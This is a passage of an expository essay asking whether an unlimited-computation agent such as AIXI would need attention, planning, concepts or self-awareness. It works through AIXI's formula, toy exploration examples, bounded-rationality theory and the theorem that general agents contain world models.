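# Would an agent with unlimited computing power need attention, planning, concepts or self-awareness?

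## The unlimited agent and what needing a function means

Attention, planning, concepts and self-awareness are four functions of the human mind that people commonly take as signs of intelligence. Attention selects some of the information available at a given moment. Planning means working out where different courses of action would lead before starting any of them. Concepts sort individual things into kinds, so that what a child learns from one dog carries over to the next. Self-awareness, in the modest sense used here, means representing one's own body, behaviour or reasoning and using that representation to decide what to do.

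Every known mind that attends, plans, forms concepts or thinks about itself also has limited time, limited memory and a brain that calculates slowly. We therefore cannot tell from studying these minds which of these functions intelligence itself requires and which only compensate for those limits. To separate the two, we can imagine an agent that computes instantly and without limit but still learns about the world only through its senses. Would this agent need any of these functions?

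Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) points out that unlimited computing power would be enough to solve chess, but not to drive a car or survive in nature. A chess player knows the rules, so with enough computing power they could follow every possible game to its end. Drivers are not given the rules by which the world works, and nobody has even stated precisely what problem they have to solve. Hutter proposes to state it with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that acts as well as possible in a world it does not yet know. *AIXI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this agent to the perfect rolling sphere of physics exercises, an unrealistic case that one has to understand before the harder ones.

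### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent performs an action, $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. The action might be the movement of a limb and the observation a camera image. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the full record of past actions and percepts, and a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. In the simplest version, which *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) sets out in a single line, the agent runs for a fixed number of cycles, $m$, and tries to maximize its total reward over them.

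At the start the agent knows nothing about its environment, so it considers every computable possibility. Each hypothesis is a program, $q$, that reads the agent's actions and outputs percepts. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each additional bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a fair coin once for each bit. Hutter presents this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts with Ockham's preference for simple ones. Noisy environments need no separate treatment, because a noisy world is a mixture of deterministic ones.

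AIXI learns by eliminating programs. After each cycle, it compares the percepts it received with what each program would have printed in response to the same actions, and drops any program that got one wrong. The remaining programs keep their original weights, so each one's share of the total grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* compares the agent to an ideal scientist who starts with the whole class of possible environments and narrows it as data come in.

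What remains is to pick an action, and here is the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Those percepts include the ones the agent has already received, so programs that contradict the history contribute nothing. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the last. The alternating maxima and sums are to its left. The innermost pair covers the final cycle. For each possible action,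 it sums over every percept that might arrive, then selects the action with the largest sum. The pair before it does the same for the previous cycle, and so on back to the present, where "arg max" gives the best action rather than its value.

The agent takes the action with the highest weighted total of future reward, assuming that it will see the resulting percept and choose the best action again in each cycle until the end. The alternation of actions and percepts matters because later actions can depend on percepts that have not arrived yet. Hutter compares this calculation to minimax search in games, where a player works back from the end through alternate moves, except that the agent averages over the world's possible responses instead of assuming an opponent's best reply.

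### Going left or right

Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to one. Scaling doesn't change any decision, so the formula omits it. The agent has two actions. "Left" gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds. "Right" gives 0 in the 3-bit world and 1 in the 5-bit world.

An agent that always goes left earns $0.5m$ over $m$ cycles. It also learns nothing, because both programs predict the same 0.5 and neither can ever fail. The alternative is to try right once and then keep whichever action is better. In the 3-bit world this agent gets 0, finds that the 5-bit program is wrong, and goes left for the remaining $m-1$ cycles. In the 5-bit world it gets 1 every time. The weighted average is

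$$0.8 \times 0.5(m-1) + 0.2 \times m = 0.6m - 0.4,$$

which is greater than $0.5m$ only when $m$ is greater than 4. With two cycles to live, exploring is worth 0.8 and staying left 1.0. With four the options tie at 2.0. With ten, exploring is worth 5.6 against 5.0, and AIXI goes right.

All of the gain comes from alternating maximum and sum, which lets the outcome of the trial change what the agent does next. An agent that had to fix its sequence of moves in advance would never go right, because each move to the right would yield an average reward of 0.2, while each move to the left yields 0.5.

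An observer would call the ten-cycle agent curious and the two-cycle agent incurious, but the formula has no term for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, contrasts this with systems whose designers add a bonus for novelty. AIXI explores only where it expects the information to be useful, and it stops once it is certain enough.

### Which limits AIXI escapes

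A computational limit is a bound on how much an agent can calculate or store. AIXI has no such limit, so it can keep its complete history, test every program against that history, and follow every possible future to the end of its life. In the model, AIXI and its environment take turns, so the environment waits while AIXI calculates, however long that would take on a real machine.

An informational limit is a bound on what an agent has observed, and computing power does not remove it. In the example, an agent told which world it was in would earn half a point per cycle in the 3-bit world and a full point in the 5-bit one, or $0.6m$ on average. AIXI, when it explores, ends up 0.4 short of that. The shortfall from the best possible performance is its regret, which here comes entirely from having to find out which world it is in.

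The loss can be far greater. Hutter describes two worlds in which the first action fixes all later rewards: one action leads to reward 1 in every later cycle and the other to reward 0, and the worlds differ only in which action is which. No agent does well in both, because it learns which world it is in only after choosing. In another of his cases, exactly one of $N$ possible actions is correct. Whatever order an agent tries them in, in some world the correct one comes last, after $N-1$ errors. For a lock with ten thousand combinations, that means 9,999 failures, and unlimited thought beforehand does not reduce that number.

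Having only one body and a narrow sensory channel also restricts the agent. The formula takes the sets of possible actions and percepts as given. In each cycle, AIXI performs one action and receives one percept, and if its camera points north, it does not see what happens to the south. Genewein and colleagues list similar restrictions that would apply even to a superintelligence: some experiments cannot be simulated precisely enough and have to run in real time, building things takes time and energy, and instruments measure with finite precision. In the 2012 survey, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. It would begin with essentially no knowledge of our world, and without a teacher to guide it at first, it "would simply run out of battery".

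So AIXI escapes only the computational limits. Showing that one of the four functions saves calculation is therefore not enough to show that the unlimited agent could do without it, because the same function may also reduce the number of observations the agent needs, or determine where a single pair of eyes should point.

### Four senses of "need"

The word "need" also has to be defined. Hutter lists many mental traits and writes that a few are built into AIXI while most "have to be emergent", adding that most of these claims still need to be studied. But a trait might emerge as a step in the agent's calculation or only as a pattern in its behavior, which are quite different findings. If curiosity means a drive to find things out for their own sake, the left/right example is a convenient test of this difference.

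A function is *needed for the result* if no agent without it could do as well. Curiosity is not needed in this sense, because AIXI has no such drive and still earns $0.6m - 0.4$. But an agent does need to make the trip to the right, since it cannot earn more than $0.5m$ otherwise. The result therefore requires a particular behaviour, but not a particular way of producing it.

A function is *present in the process* if the agent's computation carries it out as a separate step. In this sense, weighing hypotheses is present in AIXI's process. A lookup table is a policy stored as a list of histories with an action beside each. In the left/right world with ten cycles, an agent using the table goes right first. If the reward is 1, it keeps going right, and if the reward is 0, it goes left from then on. This agent takes the same actions as AIXI and gets the same reward, but it looks up each action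 instead of working it out.

Such tables exist well beyond toy cases. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, observe that for a fixed lifetime there are only finitely many distinct policies, so the optimal one can be stored in a finite number of bits. Their *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) treats an AIXI that lives forever but gives later rewards less and less weight. A table of its first $k$ steps, followed by an arbitrary fixed action, scores as close to AIXI as one likes if $k$ is large enough. These tables would be absurdly big, but size is a computational limit, so it doesn't constrain the unlimited agent.

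Content is *recoverable from behaviour* if an observer could reconstruct it from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an observer knows the payoffs but not how much weight the agent gives to the 5-bit world. If that weight is $p$, then by the arithmetic above a trial is worthwhile when $p$ is greater than $1/(m+1)$. An agent that goes left when it has three cycles to live and right when it has five must therefore have a $p$ between one sixth and one quarter, and further tests with other payoffs would narrow the range. The observer would infer the same range from lookup tables copied from AIXI for the same lifetimes, even though they contain no probabilities, so recovering a belief from behaviour does not show that the agent calculated with it.

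Finally, a function may be *part of the definition* of intelligence, so a thing without it would not count as intelligent, however well it performed. A philosopher might deny on this ground that the lookup table is intelligent. Calculating rewards can't refute her, because her claim is about what the word "intelligent" covers. She does need to support it in some other way, such as with an account of what people value or explain when they use the word. Without such support, she is answering the question by stipulation.

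### What AIXI's optimality amounts to

Much of the argument about the four functions concerns whether the optimal agent has or does without each one, so it matters in what sense AIXI is optimal. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the simplicity weights. (The same average is the Legg–Hutter measure of any agent's intelligence.) AIXI still does not earn the most in every environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as Bayes-optimal with respect to its prior, which is the set of weights it starts with.

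That is close to being true by definition, as Hutter acknowledged in 2003 when he suggested that one might regard AIXI as "optimal by construction". He compares AIXI with a Bayesian gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler traditionally assumes that all odds are equally likely and plays to maximise expected winnings, and statisticians widely accept the exact solution as optimal. AIXI does the same with all computable worlds in place of the slot machines and simplicity weights in place of equal ones. Someone who doubts those starting weights has no reason to be impressed that AIXI is optimal under them.

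Hutter had also proved a result that doesn't refer to a prior: no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in one. In the paper on bad priors, Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every policy. For any policy and any given rival, one can write an environment that, once the two act differently, rewards the policy forever and gives the rival nothing. The result therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

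AIXI is also incomputable, as Leike and Hutter argue in the computability paper. Suppose that some program computed AIXI's actions. Another program could then act as an environment that runs the first to predict each action. It gives a reward of 0 as long as AIXI acts as predicted, and a reward of 1 in every cycle from the first departure onwards. This environment is among AIXI's hypotheses, with some fixed weight. As the zeros accumulate, the reward AIXI expects from acting as predicted falls close to zero, until departing has a higher expected reward. AIXI then departs from the prediction, which contradicts the assumption that the first program computes its actions.

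In a 2012 survey, Hutter called AIXI limit-computable, meaning that some program could keep revising a guess that eventually settles on the right answer. Leike and Hutter later found that AIXI as usually defined is not limit-computable. One reason is that two actions can have exactly equal value, as left and right do at $m = 4$. The tie is easy to see in the toy case, but in general it is harder to establish that two values are equal than to tell which of two unequal values is larger. A version that only has to come within some small margin of the best value, and that counts rewards even in futures where the environment ends, is limit-computable.

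The unlimited agent is thus more than a very large computer, because no finite amount of computation is enough to run AIXI exactly. Hutter's scaled-down version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps, and needs computation of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. This is finite, though $2^l$ already exceeds $10^{30}$ when $l$ is 100. Because AIXI is not computable and considers only computable hypotheses, none of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself.

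A program's length depends on the reference machine, the machine that runs it. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the machine alters the total number of errors by at most a constant. Hutter thought in 2003 that AIXI, too, depended only slightly on the choice. But a constant can be decisive for an agent that acts, because it sees only the consequences of what it did, while a predictor sees the correct answer each time, whatever it guessed, and so can correct a bad start. Suppose another machine swaps the two lengths in the example, so that the world where going right gives a reward of 1 has the 3-bit program. That world's weight is now 0.8, going right is worth $0.9m - 0.1$, and the agent goes right even if it has only one cycle.

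Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" can keep the agent from ever exploring. Suppose the example also has a third world, in which left still gives 0.5 but the first step to the right brings 0 for ever. If this world has one sixth of the total weight, and the other two still split the rest four to one, exploring is worth $\tfrac{5}{6}(0.6m - 0.4)$, or about $0.5m - 0.33$, which is less than the $0.5m$ from going left, however long the agent lives. The agent therefore always goes left, and since all three worlds agree about left, nothing it observes lowers the third world's weight. More generally, for any computable policy there is a reference machine on which AIXI sticks to that policy, so long as it expects the policy to bring more than some small reward. AIXI can then get stuck pulling one poor lever, or predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing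 by coin flip. On some machines "do nothing" has almost the highest score available. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior under which AIXI*tl* takes no actions at all.

Leike and Hutter think these machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory criterion for a natural machine. We could require that a machine be able to imitate some ordinary machine with only a few extra bits of program, but we would then have to choose the ordinary machine. The requirement would also still allow some dogmatic machines. If the agent abandons the dogma only when expected reward falls below a thousandth, the dogmatic machine can run any ordinary program with ten extra bits.

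Some priors do no lasting damage. A Bayesian agent converges on the best policy if it considers only worlds of a standard type in which no mistake is permanent, and if it looks ever further ahead. For the full range of computable worlds, the known remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would choose to, given its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names one such method, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weight it currently gives each one, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. But an agent that explores enough to learn the best policy in any computable world must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous.

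An agent has its prior before it observes anything, so a bad prior is an informational handicap that unlimited computation doesn't fix. In the example, whether even one step to the right was worth taking depended on two bits of program length. A claim about what AIXI wouldn't need therefore applies to the unlimited agent in general only if it holds across reasonable priors.

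## The view that these functions cope with limits

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon gave this view its modern form in two papers published in 1955 and 1956, and his idea is now known as bounded rationality. According to Lieder and Griffiths (2020) in *Resource-rational analysis*, Simon argued that a rational way of deciding has to suit both the structure of the environment and the limits of the mind. He counted those limits among the conditions a mind adapts to, writing that "what we call 'the environment' may lie, in part, within the skin".

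His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The first is unsatisfactory, but the second pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so they take it without looking at the other five.

Stopping early saves both looking and thinking, but an agent with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, only needs to save looking. If inspecting a gamble takes a cycle and AIXI has few cycles left, it may also stop at the second one. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar distinction between their theory and the economist George Stigler's 1961 work on how long to shop around. Stigler counted the cost of finding out prices, and they also count the effort of thinking about them.

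### Three human limits

Thomas Griffiths makes the broadest version of the argument in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He argues that human minds solve all their problems with limited time, computation and communication, and he derives different features of our intelligence from each limit.

Limited time restricts how much experience people can learn from. Even a long life provides less than a million hours of data, and people could not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to learn to recognise a tiger. They therefore need strong inductive biases, which are all the factors other than the data that influence what a learner concludes. Computation is limited because each person has only one brain of fixed capacity, so we break problems into parts, set subgoals and reuse old solutions. Communication is limited because we cannot copy the contents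 of one brain into another. Griffiths traces language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals to this limit.

Unlimited computing power would remove only the second of these limits. AIXI, like us, runs for a limited time and receives one percept in each cycle, so it has as much reason as we do to learn quickly, and its prior serves as an inductive bias. It also has no direct access to other agents' observations, so it could still gain from being told things. On Griffiths's division, then, unlimited computing power would make only the features that cope with limited computation superfluous.

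Griffiths argues that forming subgoals "is not a necessary part of intelligence", because an agent with enough computation can plan all the way to the final goal. Experts at the board game Go have found the play of AI systems alien, and Griffiths thinks we should expect this when moves are chosen for a small advantage many steps later. He also gives the example of Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using intermediate aims such as completing one side and a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences, a method that fits in a booklet. The shortest solutions never take more than 20 moves, but they have little structure, and Griffiths describes them as a gigantic lookup table.

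In the Go case, the agent without subgoals has lost a way of simplifying planning, but it still plans, because it works out where its moves lead.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, gives a reason to think that these limits apply to good computers as well as brains. A regulator might know exactly how a drug's safety, the design of a trial and the laboratory's procedures together produce a test result. She would still have to calculate how likely the result would be if the drug were safe and if it were not. Assuming $P \neq PP$, a standard conjecture in computer science, Liu proves that no efficient method makes the best choice after every result of every such process, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. A method is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

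The proof constructs processes that leave two actions almost equally good. Which one is better depends on whether more than half of the possible inputs to some circuit make it output 1. Anyone who always chose correctly could answer that question for any circuit, which the conjecture implies nobody can do efficiently. The difficulty arises even with only two possible test results. Building a faster brain would therefore not end the scarcity of computing power, although the proof concerns the worst case and many everyday decisions may be much easier.

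### Subtracting the cost of thought

Lieder and Griffiths turn the idea into a formula. Slightly simplified, the best mental procedure $h^*$ for a brain $B$ is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}[\,u(\text{result}) \mid h\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\text{cost}(h)\,] \Big).$$

$H_B$ is the set of procedures that the brain can carry out, and $u$ measures how good the resulting decision or belief is. The cost term is what the brain could have gained by spending the same time and mental effort on something else. A procedure that maximises the difference is resource-rational. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution and learning have mostly solved this equation already and left us with simple rules, so people do not have to solve it in their heads, which would itself take time and effort.

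To apply the formula to the unlimited agent, we set the cost to zero and check what the best procedure no longer contains. We also have to widen $H_B$ to include every possible procedure, because removing the cost of a brain's operations doesn't give it new ones. Lieder and Griffiths allow, for example, for brains that can count and remember but cannot apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The expectation in the first term stays, because the agent still doesn't know which world it is in.

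In the left/right example, suppose the agent learns at the start whether it will live for two cycles or ten, with equal chances of each. If it always goes left, it earns 1.0 or 5.0, an average of 3.0. If it follows the rule "try right once, whatever happens", it earns 0.8 or 5.6, an average of 3.2. If it works out each time whether the trial is worthwhile, it earns 1.0 or 5.6, an average of 3.3, minus whatever reward it loses by calculating. The rule is best if calculating loses more than 0.1 and following the rule loses nothing, but an agent that loses nothing by calculating has no use for the rule.

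But a lookup table with one entry for each lifetime also earns 3.3, and once resource use carries no penalty, the formula gives no reason to prefer calculating to looking up. The test can therefore show that a function is not needed for the result, but not whether the process that produces the result would include it.

Lieder and Griffiths apply this reasoning to goals. They write that, from the standpoint of expected utility, "there is no reason why people should have goals in the first place". An agent with unlimited computing power would score every outcome on a graded scale. People choose a subgoal and work backwards from it, which lets them ignore the vast majority of possible states and sequences of actions.

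They treat attention similarly, as a response to a world with more information than we can process. Economists' models of rational inattention start from the same idea. Limited processing may also explain why we leave things out of our reasoning. They cite a 2015 analysis by Icard and Goodman, which found that it is often best to ignore all but the one to three most relevant variables. The argument also applies to one form of self-awareness. A person with limited time can use an estimate of how much further thought would improve a decision, but an agent with unlimited computing power would not need to ration its thinking.

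### Deciding from one sample

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) works through an example in which people learn to sort objects into two categories and then classify new ones. Their average answers match those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule by its probability, but each individual's answers do not. Each person seems to pick one or a few rules, with more probable rules picked more often, and to answer accordingly.

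To find out whether this is a mistake, Vul and colleagues model a choice between two options. Given everything the agent has observed, the better option is right with probability $p$, somewhere between 0.5 and 1. An ideal agent always chooses it. A sampling agent instead imagines $k$ possible states of the world, drawn according to their probabilities, and goes with the majority. If the majority favours the better option with probability $q$, the sampling agent is right with probability

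$$qp + (1-q)(1-p).$$

With one sample, $q$ equals $p$, so at $p = 0.7$ the agent is right 58% of the time and the ideal agent 70%.

However, samples take time, so an agent that thinks longer about each decision makes fewer decisions. The table shows the model's results for values of $p$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, where a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one. One unit of time is the time needed to take one sample.

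| Samples per decision | Right answers | Points per decision | Points per 1,000 units, if acting takes 5 | Points per 1,000 units, if acting takes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 55.6 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 0.40 | 50.0 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0.43 | 42.9 | 17.1 |
| Infinitely many | 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first sample provides two thirds of the accuracy that sampling can add. If acting takes only five times as long as sampling, more samples aren't worth the extra time, and Vul and colleagues find that one is best for all ratios below 10 with these payoffs. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it may be better to guess without sampling. Someone with 100 seconds, who needs a second to act and a second to sample, can guess 100 times and expect to earn $50 at a dollar for each right answer. With one sample per decision, they can make only 50 decisions and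 would have to get every one right to earn as much.

The result changes little under different assumptions. More flexible stopping rules, such as sampling until one option is far enough ahead, use about the same number of samples. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of assumptions about how much effort each sample takes. As that effort falls, the best number of samples rises faster when there are many options.

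Vul and colleagues also examined whether people take more samples when more is at stake. They used 25 experiments on probability matching, the habit of choosing a lever that pays out 70% of the time on about 70% of trials instead of on every trial. Deciding from one sample would produce this pattern. The estimated number of samples rose with the money at stake (correlation 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). But they inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the better lever, so the correlation shows that people choose better when more is at stake, which they might do for reasons other than taking more samples. The model also assumes that people can draw samples with the right probabilities.

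If sampling took no time, only the points per decision would matter, and the agent should take infinitely many samples. Deciding from a single sample would then be worse, because its only advantage is the time it saves. The ideal agent in the table is still wrong a quarter of the time, because it has not observed enough to do better.

### Whether costs can be made to fit anything

One objection to this view is that the cost term gives researchers too much freedom. Suppose an agent lives for ten cycles and always goes left, forgoing 0.6 points on average. If we assume that considering the alternative would take away 0.7 points, always going left becomes optimal. Researchers could justify any behaviour this way by assigning a high enough cost to every other procedure.

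Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge the danger, since their method tells researchers to revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails. They want researchers to measure limits independently, for instance by timing nerve signals or testing working memory. Where that isn't possible, they say, we should judge a model by how well it predicts phenomena it was not built to explain. They admit that researchers often estimate the limits by fitting them to the data.

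Some work meets the higher standard. Lieder and colleagues programmed a computer to derive the best strategies for choosing between bets whose payoffs stay hidden until the player clicks on them. It produced a strategy that psychologists had not described, which was to look only at the payoffs for the most probable outcome and stop at the first one that is high enough. A follow-up experiment found people using this strategy in the kind of problem for which it is optimal. In simple perceptual judgements, however, people gather more evidence before deciding than they would if they made the best trade-off between speed and accuracy.

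Lieder and Griffiths answer several objections in their reply to the commentaries published with the article. Davis and Marcus had pointed to everyday failures of memory. Lieder and Griffiths respond that a resource-rational mind does well on average over the situations to which it is adapted, and that ours may be adapted to navigation and social life rather than to remembering ten-digit numbers. This seems to me the weakest part of the reply, because it lets the theorist choose assumptions about the environment instead of about costs, and ancestral environments are even harder to measure than working memory.

 

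Their more general defence is that they assume the mind makes the best use of its resources because the assumption helps them search through the endless possible mechanisms, and that they never set out to prove people rational. They agree with another commentator, Rahnev, that successful models show that the assumption is useful without showing that it is true. This is a fair defence of a research method, but the original article also claims that the method explains why our mental mechanisms exist. The argument that we have subgoals because computation is scarce depends on this stronger claim.

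The objection about fitted costs doesn't affect the zero-cost test, which removes the cost term and so gives the same answer whatever costs a researcher had assumed. The objection weakens the explanation of why humans have a function, but it doesn't settle what an unlimited agent would do without that function.

### When work is free

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, notes that because AIXI's definition ignores the agent's computation, it also ignores the work an agent saves by reusing earlier results. Sunehag defines a system's *grasp* of a task as the performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of information. A system with little grasp can still succeed through *grind*, which means doing a lot of work.

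One of his examples is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as here, the contributions of the cells in between cancel out, so the answer is just the cell's original value plus that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. Someone who knows this has a better grasp of the problem. AIXI would gain nothing from the shortcut, since both methods give the same answer and it has unlimited computing power. Nor would it gain anything from a chess player's table of solved endgames, or from much of what we call expertise.

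Sunehag counts information separately from work, and this distinction shows a gap in the argument from scarcity. Suppose a program accepts exactly one string of 20 bits, and we search for it by testing the strings in order. This takes up to 1,048,576 tests, or 1,024 if we know the first ten bits. Knowing those bits reduces the work, but we could find the string without them because the program already determines the answer. But an agent that cannot see the mechanism of the combination lock has to try codes on the lock itself.

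A function that helps a limited mind may reduce the number of observations it needs, as well as the amount of calculation, and an agent with unlimited computing power would still benefit from needing fewer observations. For example, Lieder and Griffiths mention that using the same mental representations for several tasks makes it harder to do those tasks at once but speeds up learning, because what we learn in one task carries over to the others. Suppose, similarly, that locks from the same maker have four-digit codes that always share their first two digits. An agent that has opened one and recognises the make needs at most 100 attempts to open the next, instead of 10,000. It also has fewer codes to think about, which is the only part of the benefit that unlimited computing power would make worthless.

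## The view that success itself demands inner structure

Recognising the maker of a lock helps even an agent with unlimited computing power, because it leads to fewer failed attempts. A more ambitious view generalises from such cases and holds that no agent, however much computing power it has, can do well across many different tasks without a certain inner structure, such as a model of the world or the right kind of memory.

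Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives an early version of this view. They survey psychologists' definitions and derive their own, that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They compare it with a statement signed by 52 experts, which lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They argue that anyone who lacked one of these abilities would succeed in fewer environments, so a definition based on success already covers them. Yet they also describe intelligence as the effect of such capacities rather than the possession of any particular set, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans don't have, could produce the same effect. These two claims are in tension, because if something else could replace planning, then success doesn't require planning.

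### Scoring an agent by its results

Legg and Hutter turn their definition into a number:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is its score. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour, including any randomness, can be described by a computer program and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\mu$, so simpler environments get more weight, as simpler hypotheses do in AIXI.

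Because the score adds up results from all these environments, doing very well in one of them contributes little. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, since chess takes many bits to describe and the machine can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that just records which action brought the most reward after each observation. Adding up results also keeps a lucky choice from being mistaken for intelligence. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes. After a dozen rounds, yes is the sensible answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it in the thirteenth. A player who misses the pattern and says no in that round survives, but someone who habitually misses such patterns will do badly in most environments.

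The formula doesn't refer to computation. Legg and Hutter consider a resource limit in a definition of intelligence "superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if such limits are unavoidable, and wrong if they are avoidable, since it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful machine was intelligent merely because it had abundant computing power. AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, has the highest possible score, so if high scores require planning or self-awareness, AIXI must have them.

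One of their examples shows that planning can raise an agent's score without being necessary for a high one. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, which brings a small reward, or climb, which brings none. From the top it slides down whatever it does, for a reward sixteen times as large as resting would bring in that cycle. All rewards halve from one cycle to the next. An agent that considers only the next reward always rests, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs and collects more than five times as much in total. But an agent that always climbs, without looking ahead at all, does equally well in this environment. It falls behind only in others, such as one with a ladder and no slide. Any need for foresight must therefore come from having to do well across a range of environments, because a fixed habit is enough for each one alone.

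In his 2012 survey, Hutter goes through a list of traits of intelligence and considers how each relates to AIXI. Planning is built into the formula through its alternating maxima and sums. AIXI has no built-in deductive logic, since Hutter treats all knowledge of the world as uncertain and logic as the limiting case in which probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. He would like someone to show that AIXI learns to reason logically when this brings reward. The way AIXI divides the world into concepts is implicit in the programs that fit its history, but how it groups similar things is an open question. Hutter suggests that an agent may count as self-aware, in a technical sense, if it has and uses a model of itself, including parts of its own algorithm, but he leaves open whether AIXI does. His list does not include attention.

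The list describes a single optimal agent, and much of it is conjecture. AIXI plans because Hutter defined it by a planning formula, and a lookup table copied from AIXI gets the same score without planning. To show that success demands a function, one has to prove that every successful agent has it.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby tried to prove something of this kind in 1970. According to their good regulator theorem, anything that can control a system must be, in some sense, a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning it takes one definite action in each state. On the usual interpretation, this list of actions is the model, and each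 action stands for the state in which it is taken.

But every action on the list may be the same. If a pond keeps its level as long as a valve stays open, a regulator that holds the valve open whatever the weather controls the pond perfectly. By the theorem's standard, this regulator is a model of the pond, although nobody could learn anything about the pond or the weather from it.

Richens and colleagues set a higher standard for a world model, which they define as information from which one can predict, to within a known error, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They argue against Rodney Brooks's 1991 position that the world is its own best model and that an agent that keeps looking and reacting doesn't need to represent it.

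### Goals used as questions

The agent in the main theorem lives in a world with finitely many states and always sees which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent, and the odds that an action has a given outcome never change. The agent receives a goal, and its policy picks actions based on that goal and the history so far. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, $n$. Goals can also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. An observer can learn something about how the odds of the two compare by seeing which one a competent robot attempts.

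The proof turns this into a method of measurement. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, but we don't know that. We ask a robot to push it ten times and, with its first move, to commit to one of two goals: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. For $r = 2$, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so a perfect robot bets on more than two. For $r = 3$, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it bets on at most three. We see only that the robot switches its bet at $r = 3$, which is enough to place the door's probability of opening between about 0.26 and 0.36.

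The robot does not have to be perfect. If its failure rate is $d$, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1 - d$ times the best possible chance. A robot with a failure rate of 10% still has to switch at 3, because the worse option would leave it with less than two thirds of the best chance. At a failure rate of 50%, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so we would learn less about the door.

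Richens and colleagues prove that for every such agent with $n$ greater than 1, the policy alone determines each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-d)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent always does as well as possible, and 0.10 if its failure rate is one half. Greater depth can offset a higher failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 99% still reveals $P$ to within about 0.07 if that rate holds for goals of depth 10,001. But the bound is loose for rare events. At depth 101 and with no failures, it allows an error of about 0.0045 for an event with a probability of 0.001, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent at goals of limited depth and still be ignorant of rare events.

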